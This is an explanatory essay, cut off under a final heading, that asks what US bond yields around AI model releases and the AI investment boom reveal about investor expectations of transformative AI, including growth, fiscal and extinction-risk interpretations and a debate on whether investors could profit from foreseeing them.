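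The economist Robin Brooks thinks the AI explanation for higher yields is popular in Washington because it distracts from the deficit. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) looks at which parts of the US economy save more than they invest and which have to borrow. During the technology boom of the early 2000s, companies outside finance turned from net savers into net borrowers, and for a few years their borrowing matched the country's entire current account deficit. In the first quarter of 2026, these companies were still net savers, and the government was absorbing the savings.

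This is good evidence that the government is borrowing more than AI companies, but weaker evidence about what changed. A company that used to lend out $50 billion of spare cash and now spends it on chips takes as much out of the capital market as one that borrows $50 billion, but it doesn't count as a net borrower. The first-quarter figures also miss most of the year's bond sales. Deficits were already large, whereas AI companies' borrowing more than doubled in under a year.

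Most finance experts would probably agree with Brooks about the deficit's importance. In October 2026, the Clark Center, which polls panels of economists, asked whether worsening fiscal outlooks had contributed substantially to the recent rise in long-term yields across advanced economies. Weighted by confidence, 31% strongly agreed and another 50% agreed (Clark Center Forum, *What is Driving Up Yields?*, 2026). Many of those who agreed added that other factors mattered too. The panel also considered whether the supply of government bonds had raised yields, separately from inflation and default. A government selling more bonds may have to offer higher yields to find enough buyers, even if nobody doubts it will pay.

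### What happened when AI shares fell

AI shares fell after the midterm elections in November 2026, as investors worried about regulation and tighter permits for data centres. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, calls this a perfect natural experiment, because bad news for the AI boom should have lowered long-term yields if the boom had been pushing them up. Two-year and 10-year yields did fall that week, but the 10y10y forward rate did not. Brooks concludes that long-term yields are high because of a fiscal risk premium, the extra return that lenders want as US debt grows.

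He would have found a different result three weeks earlier. In the Clark Center's mid-October column, Duncan Weldon describes a dip in AI shares during which the ordinary 10-year yield dropped from above 5.3% to 5.1% within a week. This fits the AI explanation but doesn't show that AI borrowing had been holding yields up, because investors often buy government bonds when shares fall for any reason, and Weldon himself describes something of a flight into bonds. The same habit could account for November's fall in shorter-term yields.

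The 10-year real yield then rose from 2.63% on 6 November, the day before Brooks published, to 2.91% a week later, which neither side had predicted. AI shares were still under pressure at the end of the month. *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, offers part of the explanation. Over November, the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked 10-year yields, a rough measure of the inflation traders expect, shrank from 2.36 to 2.15 percentage points. The article attributes this to cheaper oil, central banks' greater willingness to raise rates, and fears that AI investment would slow.

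When expected inflation falls and ordinary yields don't change, real yields rise by the same amount. Pessimism about AI companies may therefore have helped raise real yields, which in theory should rise when investors expect more from AI. In mid-November, the rise would have looked like growing belief in transformative AI, even though investors were becoming less confident in the AI boom.

### Adding up the news

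Christensen, of the San Francisco Fed, and Rudebusch, of the Brookings Institution, tested the competing explanations more systematically. They listed 52 dates of news about US deficits between 2020 and September 2025, including official cost estimates of spending bills and the Georgia Senate runoff that gave Democrats a majority. They also listed 26 dates on which companies released major AI models, beginning with ChatGPT, and the dates of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. They measured how much the natural rate moved in a three-day window centered on each date, then added up the movements for each kind of news. If AI had driven the natural rate up, much of the rise should have occurred in the windows around AI releases.

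Averaged across the four models, the results were:

| Days counted | Change in the natural rate (basis points) |
|---|---|
| All days, from the low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025 | +116 |
| Windows around fiscal news | +23 |
| Windows around AI model releases | −28 |
| Windows around Federal Reserve meetings | −23 |

Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise in the natural rate, and the effect is not statistically significant. The rate fell around AI releases. The increase on other days was larger than the overall rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call it a puzzle. They suggest looking for a global cause, such as changes in saving or the partial reversal of globalisation.

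The study is weaker evidence against the AI explanation than the table suggests. When xAI releases a chatbot, investors don't learn how much Meta plans to borrow. Christensen and Rudebusch say that such expectations may shift gradually, through earnings calls and rumours. Their data also end before the bond sales and higher yields of 2026.

It doesn't refute Brooks either. The natural rate in this study is the short-term rate that investors expect, estimated with models that remove the extra return investors want for the risk of holding long bonds. Any fiscal risk premium would be part of that extra return. Ordinary 10-year yields, which still include it, rose a total of about 65 basis points in the fiscal windows, though this too is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Deficits may have made long loans more expensive without changing where lenders think short-term rates will settle.

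Any such premium lowers the implied AI probability. If deficits have added 65 basis points to the 30-year real yield since 2022, only 75 would be attributable to AI, and the probability would fall from 34% to 20%.

### Central banks and buybacks

Halperin told the Mercatus Center podcast in March 2026 that monetary policy is probably why long-term rates have risen since the pandemic. Central banks raised short-term rates to fight inflation, and investors who expect high short-term rates for years won't accept a much lower rate on a long-term bond.

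The 2026 figures also provide some evidence for this. Chinn (2026) shows in *Is It Real?* that the rise in US 10-year yields between late February and late September was mostly a rise in real yields rather than in expected inflation. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models of the year's rise, and in all three, higher expected short-term rates accounted for much of it, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). The Federal Reserve raised its rate on 16 September for the first time since 2023. The next day the Treasury sold 10-year TIPS at a real yield of 2.653%, the highest at such an auction since 2008, according to 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高，政府及企业借贷规模快速扩张引关注* (2026).

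Most economists think a central bank can't keep real rates high for decades, so monetary policy is a better explanation for the 10-year yield than for the 30-year. AI can also push up yields through monetary policy, for example if the Federal Reserve raises rates because data-centre construction is overheating the economy.

Policymakers disagree about whether AI should raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who says he modestly raised his long-term estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, calls AI "structurally disinflationary" because it lets the economy produce more at lower cost, which would allow the Fed to set lower rates. A change in yields might therefore reflect how investors expect Warsh to respond to AI, rather than their expectations about AI itself.

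The Treasury has meanwhile been pushing yields down. In August it announced larger buybacks of its own long-dated bonds than investors had expected, which Brooks and others saw as an attempt to cap yields. The direct effect is probably small. EconoTimes lists one November buyback of up to $750 million and another scheduled for up to $6 billion, in a market worth many trillions. But if investors expect the Treasury to step in whenever yields rise, they may accept lower yields in advance. Real yields would then understate what people expect from AI.

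### Borrowing for AI now, expecting wealth or doom later

AI could have contributed to the rise in real interest rates in two ways, both described in Barr's speech. Companies need more capital to take advantage of the technology, so they compete for loans. Households that expect higher lifetime earnings save less, so there is less money to lend.

AI could raise real interest rates because companies compete for loans, or because people save less when they expect to be rich or dead. The second effect is the consumption smoothing that Chow and colleagues rely on. It discourages investment by raising rates, whereas competition for loans comes with rising investment, and the higher rates should draw out more saving. As evidence that AI is affecting yields in 2026, investors mainly cite bond sales and spending on data centres. These show that companies want capital, and they would look the same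 if nobody expected AI to be transformative.

Companies' spending gives some information about what their managers expect, and Wachter and Wachter (2026) try to infer those expectations in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, though no company has given formal guidance for that year. They ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even.

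In their model, if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of X, companies want X times as much AI capital. They assume that a quarter of the capital wears out each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out. The initial stock was therefore $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027, which totals $2,452 billion, has to cover a year of wear on the old stock, the expansion, and three years of wear on the larger stock:

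620 × (0.25 + (X − 1) + 0.75X) = 2,452.

This gives an X of about 2.7. If productivity rises by less, the companies are throwing money away.

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to look further ahead. US shares pay dividends of about 1% of their price, and they assume that investors want a real return of about 8%, so dividends need to grow by about 7% a year. In their model, this growth comes from a 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump in productivity. But the 8% return is the sum of the 30-year TIPS yield and an allowance for the risk of shares. If government deficits pushed the TIPS yield up and share prices didn't fall, the same calculation would imply that investors expect faster growth from AI.

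The most important result for the interest-rate test is that raising expected growth from 2% to 7% adds only about half a percentage point to the safe real rate in Wachter and Wachter's model. The simple rate equation with γ at 1 gives an increase of five points. The model's increase is smaller because growth is so uncertain. The 7% average comes from many years without a boom and a few with spectacular growth, and savers who can't count on a boom still save as a precaution. The extra return investors want for holding shares rises more, by about three points.

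A normal-looking real yield could therefore be consistent with quite high hopes for AI, as long as investors were very unsure of them. This uncertainty doesn't reconcile normal yields with a confident forecast of 30% growth, because such a forecast leaves much less room for a disappointing outcome. The argument also doesn't apply to fears of extinction, which the calculation leaves out.

Wachter and Wachter admit that the managers may be wrong. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers turned out to need. Each AI company may also be building enough capacity to win a market that they can't all win, so their total spending implies more growth than any of them expects.

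In his March interview, Halperin called the 30-year real yield the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He said markets were not expecting transformative growth in the next five or ten years, and maybe not even in the next twenty, though he thinks it quite possible in the longer run. The podcast's host asked whether the bond market and Silicon Valley's investors were bound to collide eventually, and Halperin wasn't sure. He found it plausible that AI would bring something like the boom of the late 1990s, with a surge in growth and a lot of money for AI companies, but nowhere near 30% growth a year.

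## Why have bond yields fallen around AI model releases?

Nobody knows what real interest rates would be without AI, so their level is weak evidence of what investors expect from it. Economists can partly avoid this problem by looking at how rates change when investors get news about AI. According to the standard rate equation, news that brings transformative AI closer should push yields up, whether investors expect AI to make them rich or to kill them.

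Andrews and Farboodi tested this by tracking US government bonds around the release dates of major AI models, and found that yields fell. In *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, an MIT Sloan article about an early draft, Andrews called the decline "very, very surprising". He said he had thought that if they found anything, it might be rising growth expectations. The July 2026 version covers twice as many releases and finds the same puzzling decline.

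### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi used flagship model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2022 to December 2025. They chose these companies because their models appeared most often near the top of Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two AI answers. They reasoned that investors learn from a release how fast AI is improving, and that a release has less to do with a company's finances than an earnings announcement does.

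The researchers drew a window around each of the 30 dates, extending either 15 or 30 trading days on each side. The windows start early because some outsiders see models before the public does. METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week ahead. Sixteen of the dates fell in 2025, so with the longer window, a typical day that year fell in nearly four windows. To handle the overlap, they ran a regression that treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all the windows containing that day, and then added up the estimated daily effects.

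Yields move for many reasons, so the researchers also estimated how large a change to expect by chance. They replaced the release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each year the same, and reran the analysis 5,000 times. The p-value is the share of these placebo runs with a result at least as extreme as the real one.

The placebo test works only if companies choose release dates roughly at random within a year. That might be false if one company's release leads its rivals to release sooner. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran another test, in which they kept the release dates but shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test needs so much data after each release that they had to drop every release after 7 July 2025, leaving 22.

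Some releases disappoint people, so the study used a Metaculus question to separate good news from bad. The question asks when someone will announce the first general AI system, which must pass a tough Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge benchmarks. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which the study labels "faster", and later around the time of 13, which it labels "slower".

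### Yields fell mainly after good news

On average, yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. Most of the effect came from the faster releases. Around the slower ones, yields changed little compared with the placebo dates.

Economists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Testing a dozen bonds makes it more likely that at least one will meet that threshold by luck, so the study also reports p-values corrected for the number of bonds.

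| Releases | Test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Placebo dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Faster | Placebo dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Faster | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower | Placebo dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Slower | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only one of the four tests is significant for all the releases together, compared with three of the four for the faster releases. But the results are weaker in the 30-day window, which Andrews and Farboodi describe as their preferred one. Doubling the smaller of the two windows' p-values gives a single p-value for both. With the placebo dates, this is 0.078 for all releases and 0.014 for the faster ones.

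In the 15-day window, larger shifts in the Metaculus forecast also went with larger changes in yields. For 10-year TIPS the rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both measures put the releases in exactly the same order. In the 30-day window it was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

### Could it be a coincidence?

With so few releases, a single unlucky date could distort the result. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, for example, and a banking panic can lower yields on its own because investors buy government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis without each release in turn and got similar results. Leaving out two or three at a time didn't change the direction of the effect for the faster releases, but leaving out some combinations made it statistically insignificant.

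They also adjusted for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. In another check, they drew the placebo dates from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions and days when the government publishes economic statistics, in case companies time model releases around such events. Long-term bond yields still fell significantly around the faster releases.

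Results from the larger sample are more reassuring than any of these checks. The first draft, posted in July 2025, focused on 15 releases from 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around the faster releases of 2025, and seven of that year's releases came after the draft. The estimate for 2025 alone is imprecise, though, because it rests on nine faster releases.

There are still reasons to doubt that the releases caused the fall. Yields began to fall two to three weeks (10 to 15 trading days) before a release. Leaks could explain this, but the known leaks came closer to the release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) mentions a prediction market on GPT-5's release date that began to move on 3 August, four days before the model came out. Nvidia's share price also mostly moved no differently around releases than around placebo dates. This is odd, because news important enough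 to reprice US government debt might be expected to affect the company that supplies much of the AI industry with chips.

Other researchers also found falls, but much smaller ones. In Christensen and Rudebusch's three-day windows, the natural rate fell by a total of 28 basis points over 26 dates, or about one basis point per release. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* counts only the release days. Over 43 such days since January 2023, the five-year real rate starting five years ahead fell by a total of about 100 basis points, or just over two per release. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has some interest in good news for bonds. The studies also cover many of the same releases, so they don't independently confirm each other. The larger estimate in Andrews and Farboodi depends on changes over the surrounding weeks, so it is the most likely to reflect other news.

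PIMCO's count also shows that releases explain little about the long rise in yields. The same forward rate rose by about 100 basis points over the whole period, so it must have risen by about 200 on the other days combined.

### Open models and closed models

Almost all the models in the main sample are closed, meaning the company doesn't release the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Björkegren added many open-weight models to the sample, bringing it to 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and August 2025.

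Over a window of 15 trading days on each side, long-term yields fell by roughly ten basis points around the typical closed release and rose by roughly ten around the typical open one. The effect was about zero when all releases were pooled. The difference between the two kinds of release is more reliable than either effect separately, and in some tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general upward trend in yields.

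If this is right, AI progress in general doesn't lower yields. Good open and closed models are similar technology, but different companies may profit from them. A closed model might bring large profits to one company, while an open one lets thousands of firms share the gains and perhaps borrow to build their own systems. Björkegren suggests explanations like these, but he also allows that the two kinds of release may just have coincided with different market conditions.

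His results also conflict with Andrews and Farboodi's because he found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecast forward and those that pushed it back, or between models closer to and further from the frontier. Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample and still found falls in yields around the faster releases, though with less statistical significance. Björkegren's sample has a higher share of open models, including those of Alibaba and the French company Mistral. There are around two dozen releases of each kind, so a few choices about which models count as major could affect the result.

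### What a fall means in the standard model

If the effect is real, the standard rate equation, r ≈ ρ + δ + γg, implies that investors expect slower growth (g) or a smaller annual chance of extinction (δ) when yields fall. Andrews and Farboodi use a similar model, in which δ also includes the chance of such abundance that money stops mattering.

To estimate the size of the change, they looked at real interest rates on loans that begin ten years in the future. Around the average release, these rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. If the fall came entirely from growth expectations and γ is 2, investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. If growth expectations didn't change, investors lowered their estimate of the annual chance of extinction or abundance by 0.098 percentage points. The fall could also reflect a mixture of the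 two.

They also considered uncertainty. People save more when they are less sure how rich they will be, which lowers interest rates. Uncertainty about long-run growth matters more for longer loans, so if it had increased, rates should have fallen most on the longest loans, but they found no such pattern.

These numbers are hard to believe when added up. Over 30 releases, the lost growth comes to 1.47 percentage points a year, most of the roughly 2% at which rich economies normally grow. The alternative is that the annual chance of extinction or abundance fell by 2.93 percentage points, which means it must have been at least 2.93% to begin with. Investors in 2022 would then have seen at least a 45% chance of extinction or abundance between the early 2030s and the early 2050s. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the estimates surprisingly large and some of the model's assumptions implausible.

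Comparing the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds helps to narrow down why yields fell. A change in the odds of extinction or limitless abundance can't affect the ratio between these prices, because either outcome makes both bonds worthless. For example, an ordinary 10-year bond that pays $100 at the end might cost $67.56, and an inflation-linked one that pays $100 adjusted for inflation might cost $82.03. If investors come to see a 10% chance that money will be worthless by then, both bonds lose 10% of their value, and the ordinary one still costs 82% as much as the other.

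The ratio did change around AI releases. Ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones, and for bonds of nine years or longer the change was at least marginally significant. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that changing odds of doom or abundance can't be the whole explanation. Investors may have lowered their inflation forecasts, for example because they expected AI to make things cheaper.

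This result is limited because the ratio depends only on how the two bonds compare. Lower expected inflation would explain why ordinary bonds outperformed inflation-linked ones, but not why yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell. That fall could still come entirely from a lower chance of extinction or abundance.

More worryingly, yields may have fallen because investors increasingly fear a disaster that most people would survive. Andrews and Farboodi mention a model by Andrew Chen in which this could happen with AI. Their test for uncertainty might miss such a fear because it is based on growth that varies along a bell curve, not on rare catastrophes.

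### When bondholders don't get the gains

The standard model has one representative saver, who gets richer when the economy does. Maresca's 2026 model has different kinds of household, and in it growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero. According to the abstract, as reproduced on Marginal Revolution, AI in the model can automate most human labour, and the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%.

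Andrews and Farboodi explain that the mechanism depends on who lends. AI may shift wealth to people who own risky assets, such as shares in AI companies. If the people who set the price of safe bonds own few shares and live mostly on wages, they may expect to become poorer while the economy booms.

As a rough illustration, a worker with ρ at 1% and γ at 1 who expects her spending to shrink by 1% a year will lend at 0%, according to the rate equation. Shareholders who expect to be much richer would pay more than that to borrow and spend now, but nobody will lend them unlimited sums against profits that don't exist yet. Once they have borrowed all they can, the worker's willingness to save sets the rate.

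Farboodi told MIT Sloan that the falling yields were consistent with fear of job losses, and also with AI enriching entrepreneurs who are heavily invested in it while leaving everyone else worse off. She stressed that the researchers had no specific evidence for either explanation. Björkegren's results fit the second explanation fairly well, since a closed model might concentrate the gains more than an open one.

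According to Maresca's abstract, the effect on yields is "negative and muted" for all maturities, even if companies adopt AI very quickly. It would be strange for individual product releases to repeatedly lower yields by ten basis points if the full arrival of AI that can do most jobs has only a muted effect.

Whether interest rates rise or fall also depends on what the economic model includes. In Maresca's 2025 model, competition to own capital pushes rates up, because a bond doesn't give lenders a share of the AI. Lenders in the 2026 model accept a low rate because they need somewhere safe to put their money. Both motives are plausible, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

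None of this changes the effect of extinction risk. The argument depends on some people gaining from AI and borrowing while others lose and save, and extinction would leave neither group.

### When the rich save more

Wealthy people spend a smaller share of their income than others do. If AI makes them much wealthier, they will save and lend more, and interest rates may fall even if workers aren't worried. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) builds a model around this idea, often called a savings glut.

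In Caballero's model, workers spend all their wages, and capitalists own everything, including the AI. Capitalists enjoy being wealthy as well as spending, and the parameter θ (theta) measures how much. Once the economy has settled down, the real interest rate is

r = ρ / (1 + θW),

where W is the capitalists' wealth. With ρ at 4% and θW at 1, the rate is 2%. If their wealth then triples, θW rises to 3 and the rate falls to 1%. These numbers are only for illustration, as are those in Caballero's own charts. Workers do fairly well in the model. Their share of income falls, but their wages end up higher, because companies also give them more equipment to work with.

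An economy with little AI won't reach the wealthy state on its own if investors price everything correctly. They have to overestimate the return on AI for a while, so that share prices rise and companies build data centres. The boom collapses if investors learn the true return too soon, but if the optimism lasts long enough, the data centres remain after share prices fall back and the economy continues to the wealthy state.

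During the boom, however, interest rates rise. Investors think they will earn an extra return of x on AI, so the real interest rate is the return they actually earn plus x. Rates are lower only in the long run. Andrews and Farboodi cite Caballero's January draft, whose abstract emphasises that the capitalists' growing savings help to fund the boom. The July version distinguishes more clearly between high rates during the boom and low rates in the long run.

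Caballero takes the falls in yields as support for the model. He suggests that a good release makes investors expect a richer economy, and so lower rates, in the long run. If so, rates should fall most for loans far in the future, while short-term real rates should hold up or rise. But around the faster releases, real yields fell most on short-dated bonds, which fits poorly with an economy in the middle of an AI boom.

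Caballero leaves extinction out, but it is easy to add. A constant annual chance of extinction, δ, works like extra impatience, and the formula becomes

r = (ρ + δ) / (1 + θW).

Extinction risk therefore still raises the interest rate, but by less when capitalists are wealthy. When θW is 3, an annual risk of 1% adds a quarter of a percentage point, compared with a full point in the standard equation. If Caballero is right about how the rich save, bond yields would be a less sensitive measure of extinction risk than the standard equation implies.

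### When growth pays the government's debts

Faster growth would make the US government's large debts easier to repay, and so make its bonds safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that good news about AI should therefore lower Treasury yields, even if investors expect AI to raise growth.

They start with rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, federal revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth therefore raises revenue much more than it raises spending. When people earn more, they pay more tax, and some move into higher tax brackets. Medicare spending depends mostly on how many people turn 65, and Social Security payments rise only with prices once a person has retired.

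They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would raise the value of the government's $32.1 trillion debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 70 basis points, even with real interest rates rising alongside growth, as in standard theory. If real rates didn't rise, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. Uncertainty about growth also raises the value of the debt, because in their model good surprises add more than equally large bad ones subtract.

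In an earlier draft of Andrews and Farboodi's study, which covered 17 releases, the 10-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. If yields fall by 70 basis points for every 0.1 points added to expected annual growth, investors would only have to raise their growth forecast by about 0.013 points per release to explain that drop. That is much easier to believe than the numbers from the standard model.

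The calculation is shaky. The same article also gives 101 basis points for the 0.1-point scenario. The government will probably run deficits for decades, so the surpluses of the next 30 years are worth minus $12.5 trillion. The value of the debt therefore depends entirely on what happens after 2055, and the researchers choose that later value to match the debt's current price. They also admit that Congress might give the money away. It cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, and the surpluses of the late 1990s were gone within a couple of years.

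Some independent evidence suggests that investors worry about the government's finances. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries and sell them on bad fiscal news. PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases to a smaller term premium (the extra return investors want for holding long bonds), which would fit the fiscal explanation. It attributes the other half to lower expected short-term rates, which fit that explanation less well.

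More direct evidence points against the idea that yields fell because AI news made US debt safer. If it had, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of that. They also expected the gap between corporate and government yields to widen after good AI news if only the government had become safer, but it didn't. Default insurance doesn't cover the risk that the government will inflate its debts away, but inflation-linked bonds protect their owners from that risk, so a drop in it wouldn't explain why their yields fell too.

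Open models also fit this theory poorly. If an open model raises growth, the government can tax the proceeds just as it taxes the profits of a closed one. Yields should then fall around both kinds of release, but Björkegren found that they rose around open ones.

The fiscal argument doesn't apply to extinction, because no one would be left to pay taxes. A higher extinction risk would make government bonds less valuable and so raise their yields, as in the standard model.

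### Borrowing and disappointing releases

AI companies' borrowing also puts upward pressure on yields, so whatever made yields fall has to be strong enough to outweigh it. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes several ways in which building data centres adds to the supply of long-term debt. For example, companies may sell more long-term bonds or swap the floating-rate loans they get from private lenders into fixed-rate ones. Andrews and Farboodi mention one exception. If companies can't undo an investment and don't yet know what to build, they may respond to good news by waiting, which reduces borrowing for a while.

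Yields also don't rise when a release is disappointing, which none of the three rival explanations predicts. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that many of the "slower" releases weren't bad news. The forecast on a different Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040, rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and 0.5 around the slower ones. This is suggestive at best. Nearly all the movement came in 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 the forecast was already above 95% and had little room to rise.

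### A benchmark that can move either way

In the standard theory, a low yield is evidence that investors expect neither abundance nor extinction. If any of the rival explanations is right, a low yield is still evidence that investors don't expect extinction, but they could expect AI to raise growth to 11% and accept an ordinary return on government bonds anyway. A low yield then wouldn't show that forecasts of explosive growth are exaggerated.

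A low yield would also be weaker evidence that investors don't expect extinction, because the two effects could cancel out. Suppose hopes of growth have lowered the 10-year yield by one percentage point, about the total fall in the forward rate across PIMCO's release days. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would raise the yield by the same amount, returning it to where it would be without AI. A 50% chance would add about seven points, which would be much harder to offset because Maresca's effect on yields is muted and Caballero's can't push the rate below zero. Bond yields are therefore still evidence against confident claims that investors expect extinction within a decade.

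The falls around releases are even harder to use as a check on AI risk estimates, because the same fall of ten basis points could have several explanations. It could mean that investors have become less worried about AI, which would support people who think researchers exaggerate the danger. It could also mean that investors expect more growth but think others will get most of it, that they think the government's debts have become safer, or that they are more afraid of a disaster they expect to survive.

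## Would investors who expect transformative AI move interest rates?

Prices become accurate because people make money by correcting them. If long-term real interest rates are too low given what AI is about to do, an investor who knows this should be able to profit by betting against long-term bonds, and enough of these bets would push rates up. But the profit has to arrive while money is still useful to the investor. It would be worth nothing if AI had killed them, and little if AI had already given them everything they wanted.

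Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested that anyone who thinks the market is wrong about AI could bet that real rates will rise, or borrow at today's rates and spend the money. In their post, they estimated that about $1 trillion was at stake in US Treasuries alone. When rates rise by one percentage point, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its duration. The average duration of privately held Treasuries was about four years, so a three-point rise would take 12%, or about $2 trillion, off a $17 trillion market. Bonds with more than ten years to run accounted for slightly over half of that loss. No trader could collect the whole $1 trillion, since it is the combined loss of all the bondholders.

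### Betting against long bonds

To bet against a bond, a trader borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. This is called shorting.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an investor is certain AI will transform the world at the end of 2036. She borrows inflation-linked bonds that make a single payment in 2056 and sells them for $100,000. At a real yield of 3%, the bonds will pay $243,000 in 2026 dollars. Her broker keeps the $100,000 as security. Assume this money also earns 3% after inflation and there are no fees, so if yields don't change, she breaks even.

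| What happens | Her $100,000 with interest | Cost of buying the bonds back | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other investors come round at the end of 2031, and the yield rises to 6% | $116,000 | $57,000 | $59,000 |
| AI unexpectedly kills everyone at the end of 2036 | $134,000 | $134,000 | $0 |
| AI unexpectedly starts 30% growth at the end of 2036, and the yield jumps to 31% | $134,000 | $1,000 | $133,000 |

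If AI kills everyone without warning, she never has to return the bonds, but she also never has a profit to spend.

If abundance arrives overnight, her $133,000 buys nothing she wants. But if abundance means 30% annual growth, bond prices will collapse as soon as investors see the growth coming, when most people are barely richer than before. They would take ten years to become 14 times richer, and the money would be valuable to her in the meantime.

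She could also lose money even if she is right about AI. In Maresca's later model, which Marginal Revolution presents, AI that can do most human work slightly lowers bond yields. If the yield on her bonds fell to 2% at the end of 2036, she would lose $29,000.

If other investors come to share her view in 2031, she has five years to spend her $59,000. If they do so only at the end of 2035, she makes about the same amount but has just a year to spend it. They don't need to be as certain as she is, because the bond formula gives a 6% yield if they see about an even chance that money will be worthless by 2056.

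### Borrowing to spend

Instead of betting against bonds, she could borrow $100,000, repayable in 2056, and spend the money now. She would benefit immediately, even if other investors never agreed with her. If AI killed everyone in 2036, she would never repay. If it made everyone rich, she could repay easily. If neither happened, she would owe $243,000 in 2056.

Chow and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year. At an interest rate of zero, that person would expect to repay only $5 on a $10 loan. The rate would have to reach 100% before the expected repayment equaled the amount borrowed.

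The difficulty is finding a lender. As one commenter on the post pointed out, nobody makes unsecured consumer loans with most of the repayment due in 15 years or more. Homeowners can get something fairly close by remortgaging for 30 years, although they have to start repaying immediately. Everyone else can only spend their savings.

The critics' main objection on the forum was that a bet on rising rates ties up money until the money no longer matters. A sensible person who expects transformative AI would therefore spend more instead, and a few people spending more can't move world interest rates. The world saves very roughly $30 trillion a year. If 10,000 believers each spent an extra $100,000 a year, saving would fall by $1 billion, or about 0.003%. One critic estimated that tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates responded. If so, interest rates reflect the views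 of well-off savers in general more than what the best-informed investors know.

AI companies are borrowing enough that it could affect interest rates. Their bond sales are a version of the same trade, except that the borrower invests the money in AI instead of spending it, and a company might borrow this way without expecting transformative AI.

### Would other investors come round in time?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish replied that the objection would apply to every bet against a market price, since all such bets rely on the price eventually moving, and traders make them all the time. In their view, anyone who refuses this bet has to believe both that AI will go from harmless to lethal almost overnight and that financial markets are bad at pricing in future events. A commenter who agreed expected faster growth, AI-assisted terrorism or wars to come before any final catastrophe, which would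 give rates time to rise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, disagreed in the comments on Chow and colleagues' post. Most bets pay off because something happens that everybody can see, such as a company reporting its profits, but after extinction nobody would be left to agree that the pessimists were right. Yudkowsky imagined a bond trader who hears the warnings and works out that if they are true he'll be dead, and if they are false he'll be embarrassed and lose his job. That trader does nothing, even a week before the end. If an asteroid were coming, astronomers could announce the date of impact and investors would believe them years in advance, but Yudkowsky doubts that people will ever agree about AI in the same way while there is still time.

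Another critic made the point with an imaginary machine that pays $100 the day after AI transforms the world. The money is worthless to the last owner, so nobody should buy the machine from the previous owner, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier sale. Its price is therefore zero even if everyone knows it will pay. Shorting bonds is better than owning the machine because a short pays off as soon as opinion changes. But that makes it a bet on what other investors will think, and AI affects the bet only if it changes their minds.

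Each side is right about a different scenario. If AI changes the economy gradually, investors will see it happening and those who bet early will profit, but if AI kills everyone with little warning, no investor can profit from having foreseen it. Low real rates are therefore evidence that investors don't expect others to become convinced of transformative AI within the next few years. They are evidence against extinction only if clear warning signs would come first.

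In Maresca's 2025 model, interest rates rise well before transformative AI arrives, but every household already believes the same forecast. The model doesn't include any way for a minority with that forecast to persuade everyone else.

### The cost of being early

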